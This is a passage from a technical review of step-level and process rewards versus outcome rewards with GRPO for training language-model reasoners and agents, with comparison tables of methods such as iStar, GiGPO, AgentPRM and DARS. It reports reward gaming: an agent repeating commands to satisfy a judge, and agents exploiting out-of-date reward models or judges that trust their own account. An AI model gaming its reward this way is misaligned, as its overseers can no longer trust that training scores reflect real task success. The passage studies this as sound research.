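The equal-time comparisons stop when the faster method uses up its token budget, so they don't show whether a dense reward would catch up later. Singh and colleagues therefore gave four variants as much training time as GRPO needed to use its whole budget, with the longer answers and eight seeds. The reward with four continuations ended 3.3 points behind GRPO. With one continuation it ended 1.1 points behind, a difference that could be chance. A variant modelled on VinePPO, an earlier method that also values steps by continuations, reused each batch for several updates and ended 1.1 points behind. Another variant also trained on the continuations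 and ended 5.2 points behind because this took so much time.

None of the four beat GRPO, but they are only adaptations of published methods. The original VinePPO outperformed GRPO in its own tests, which used nine continuations per reasoning step, models already fine-tuned on the task and a different way of updating them.

### Learned critics and implicit rewards

The same study includes a learned critic, which is closer to an AgentPRM because it predicts success from earlier attempts and needs no continuations. The critic is a linear regression on the policy's internal state, refitted in every training iteration. Singh and colleagues tested two forms of it with 24 seeds. The first credits each segment with the change in predicted success. With the same number of tokens, it ended 0.4 points behind GRPO, a difference well within chance. The second subtracts the predicted success from the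 final reward. It ended 0.7 points ahead of GRPO, but it led only at the last evaluation.

Fitting the critic added almost a quarter to training time. With equal training time, the two forms were 1.2 and 0.7 points behind. The critic was also quite inaccurate. Its reported errors imply that it explained about a quarter of the variation in success probabilities before training, compared with about 87% for four continuations. A full PRM might predict better, but it would need more compute to run.

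A pilot with three seeds used a frozen 7B mathematics PRM. Training on its scores alone reduced accuracy to 4%, compared with 41% for GRPO, and adding the outcome reward didn't prevent the collapse. When the researchers instead subtracted the PRM's prediction from the outcome, using it only as a baseline, accuracy was about the same as with GRPO.

Singh and colleagues also tested whether each dense reward moves the policy toward higher accuracy. They used separate continuations to estimate the gradient of expected accuracy, which is the direction that raises accuracy fastest. They then measured the cosine similarity between this gradient and each reward's update, using only the part that reweighting whole answers could not produce. A cosine of 1 means the same direction and 0 means no relation. The Monte Carlo reward averaged 0.84. An implicit reward, the log-ratio between the current policy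 and a reference policy, averaged −0.01, the same as Monte Carlo credits shuffled at random within each answer.

The log-ratio here is more like the progress advantage of Oh and colleagues than the implicit PRMs in iStar and PRIME, which are separate models trained on outcomes, so this result is not a test of either method.

Even a well-aligned reward can hurt training if it is weighted too heavily. In a separate study with equal numbers of updates, the Monte Carlo reward at a high weight finished 12.4 points behind GRPO, although its cosine similarity with the estimated gradient never fell below 0.96. At low weights, it finished within three points of GRPO.

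Wilhelm and Kao (2026), in *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?*, also counted the computation used to run a PRM. They trained a 3B model on mathematics with about the same total computation for each reward. The best accuracy was 70.8% with outcome rewards, 70.2% with rule-based partial credit and 71.4% with a real 7B PRM. The tests had 500 problems, so the PRM's lead over outcome rewards is three problems. These results show that training with a PRM need not collapse, but they give no reason to prefer one.

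Using the computation on better-chosen problems gave a small but repeatable gain. Before each update, Singh and colleagues predicted the success rate on 24 candidate problems and trained on eight, mostly those with predicted rates closest to 50%. With the same number of tokens, accuracy rose by 1.7 points on one model and 0.8 on another, but there was no significant gain on the other four models that used the same range of problems. On the model that gained most, doubling GRPO's learning rate worked equally well. DAPO's sampling method lost 1.8 points because it discards groups in which every attempt succeeds or every attempt fails, and those groups still counted towards the budget.

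### What carries over to agents

Continuations take a lot of compute in mathematics and even more for agents. By the same calculation, with one continuation per step, they account for 82% of the tokens for a 10-step attempt and 97% for a 64-step one, which is about the average length Zhang cites for software-engineering agents. The saving in time is also likely to shrink, because an agent has to wait for a website or a test run after every step, while continuations in mathematics only require generating text.

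The extra computation for a second model probably matters less in agent training than in mathematics. In the mathematics runs, GRPO spent about 60% of its time updating the model, so extra computation was noticeable. In agent training, generating attempts takes most of the time, so iStar generally kept its lead over GiGPO even when Liu and colleagues compared them by GPU hours.

Finer credit may also improve each update more for agents than for mathematics models. The mathematics answers had at most 768 tokens, whereas an agent's attempt can contain dozens of separate decisions that share one outcome. GiGPO's leads of 9 to 13 points over GRPO support this, though nobody measured those leads under a fixed total budget. The mathematics results are therefore strong evidence against sampling continuations from every step, but only weak evidence against AgentPRM or iStar, which don't do so.

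### Head-to-head tests on agents

Few experiments on agent tasks directly compare learned or judge-based step scores with rules or judge-free scores. The table lists the main ones, with success rates in percent.

| Comparison | Result | Runs per method | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| iStar against the game's own step rewards, VisualSokoban | 93.0 against 87.5 | 1 | The rule gives most moves the same penalty |
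| iStar against GiGPO, WebShop | 86.5 against 84.1 | 3 | The lead is within chance |
| iStar against GiGPO, VisualSokoban | 91.7 against 85.9 | 3 | Best checkpoint chosen on the tasks used for the score |
| PRO-CUA's judge against a reference-action rule, on the same states | 36.8 against 34.7 | No error bars | The rule penalises valid alternatives |
| GiGPO with DARS against GiGPO alone, 1.5B, ALFWorld | 96.9 against 86.9 | 1 | The judge knows whether the attempt succeeded |
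| Frozen judge against fixed code as the source of penalties (RLVP) | 0 against 33 | 3 | No outcome reward in any run |
| Progress advantage against a trained AgentPRM, choosing WebShop attempts | 35 against 33 | 100 tasks | Tests selection only, not training |

Each comparison removes one common source of error by holding the base model fixed or, in the last case, the set of attempts. None gives both sides the same total budget the way Singh and colleagues do, though Liu and colleagues come closest with their curves by GPU hour. The extra cost is probably modest for iStar and DARS, but GPU hours exclude a judge's fees if the developer pays for each call.

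The choice of baseline matters more. iStar and PRO-CUA's judge were both compared with weak rules. The RLVP experiment is biased the other way, because Li and Shi developed their rules carefully and compared them with a judge based on a 1.7B model. No experiment in the table compares a well-trained PRM with a carefully designed progress rule, which is the comparison a developer would most want to see.

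Published results for the same baseline can also differ by more than the gap between methods. *Granularity-Adaptive Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites two ALFWorld results for GiGPO with a 1.5B model, 86.7% from one paper and 93.3% from another that used newer software and showed the agent more of its history. This 6.6-point difference is larger than iStar's lead over GiGPO in either environment.

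The paper's own method, GACA, gives GiGPO's step advantage more weight relative to its whole-attempt advantage where the agent's response was less probable than usual. GACA reached 96.9% in a single training run, at update 275, the best of the checkpoints tested every five updates. At update 150 the same run scored 92.2%, below the higher of the two GiGPO figures. The last checkpoint, after twice as much training, scored 96.1%, so most of the improvement came from longer training rather than from choosing the best checkpoint.

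Its internal tests are more informative because they share one training and selection procedure. The best fixed balance reached 93.1% success, and shuffling the weights among the steps of each attempt reduced this to 88.5%. The method needs no scorer, and its added calculations took 0.09 seconds of a 372-second training iteration. If the gain holds up in repeated runs, a PRM should have to beat this kind of baseline as well as GRPO.

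### A newer test that combines rules and a judge

*Lean4AgenticRL* (Wang, Friedland and colleagues, 2026) trained software agents with both kinds of step reward. The agent first writes a plan for its task, and a language model later matches each step to a stage of the plan. Code checks whether each stage met its goal where possible, and a judge decides the rest. Separate rules penalise individual steps for faults such as repeating a command. The step rewards apply only when all attempts at a task fail or at least 75% succeed, because outcomes alone give a less stable signal in those cases.

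With a 9B model, this method passed the best outcome-only checkpoint within 10 training steps on software repair and within 30 on terminal tasks. This comparison counts training steps but not the judge's compute. The GRPO baseline was also unstable. On software repair, it improved for 15 steps but fell back to about its starting level by step 20, so better tuning might have narrowed the gap considerably.

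Removing the rules for single steps lowered success on SWE-bench Verified from 56.0% to 49.4%, or 33 fewer bugs fixed out of 500. Without the rules, the agent repeated commands 67% more often than before training, apparently to satisfy the judge. The judge-based rewards still left the agent above its starting score of 44.0%, but simple rules against obvious tricks accounted for more than half of the total gain.

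The full 9B training run used 64 GPUs for 160 hours, or 10,240 GPU-hours. That is about seven times the computation used for all 1,668 mathematics runs combined, which helps explain why agent papers often report a single run.

### The methods side by side

| Method | What it needs | Where it applies | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome reward with GRPO | Groups of attempts and a check of the result | Tasks the agent sometimes solves | Gives no signal when all attempts have the same result |
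| Continuations from every step | Many extra agent steps and an environment that can restart anywhere | Short tasks in fast simulators | The cost outweighs the better credit |
| AgentPRM (Choudhury) | Thousands of attempts per round and a second model | Tasks with a reliable outcome and cheap attempts | The agent exploits a PRM that has too little data or is out of date |
| AgentPRM (Xi and colleagues) | 16 attempts per training task, a second model and, for beam search, copies of the environment | Guiding a capable agent through a search | Does little for agents that propose few good actions; did poorly in outside tests with other tools |
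| InversePRM | Expert demonstrations, new attempts and a second model | Tasks with good examples but no test of success | Penalises good routes that the expert doesn't use |
| iStar | A second model in training and a way to rank attempts | Tasks with a checkable result or an overall rating | Can learn the right total but divide it wrongly among the steps |
| GiGPO | States that recur across attempts | Text games and websites with stable pages | Reduces to GRPO when no states match; misjudges actions when matching states hide differences |
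| IGPO | A short, known answer to each question | Answering questions by searching | Can reward a lucky guess |
| Progress advantage | The weights of a trained model and of its reference | Choosing among finished attempts | Reflects whatever the earlier training rewarded |
| Judge of single steps (PRO-CUA) | One call per proposed action | Screens where a good action is easy to recognise | Repeats systematic errors and may believe the agent's own account |
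| Judge's marks with fixed code (DARS) | One call per attempt and a hand-written structure of requirements | Tasks whose requirements someone can list | Misreads broken or repaired requirements |
| Fixed rules | Knowledge of the task, writing time and processor time | Tool calls, software tests and forbidden actions | Miss whatever nobody wrote down; penalties alone teach inaction |
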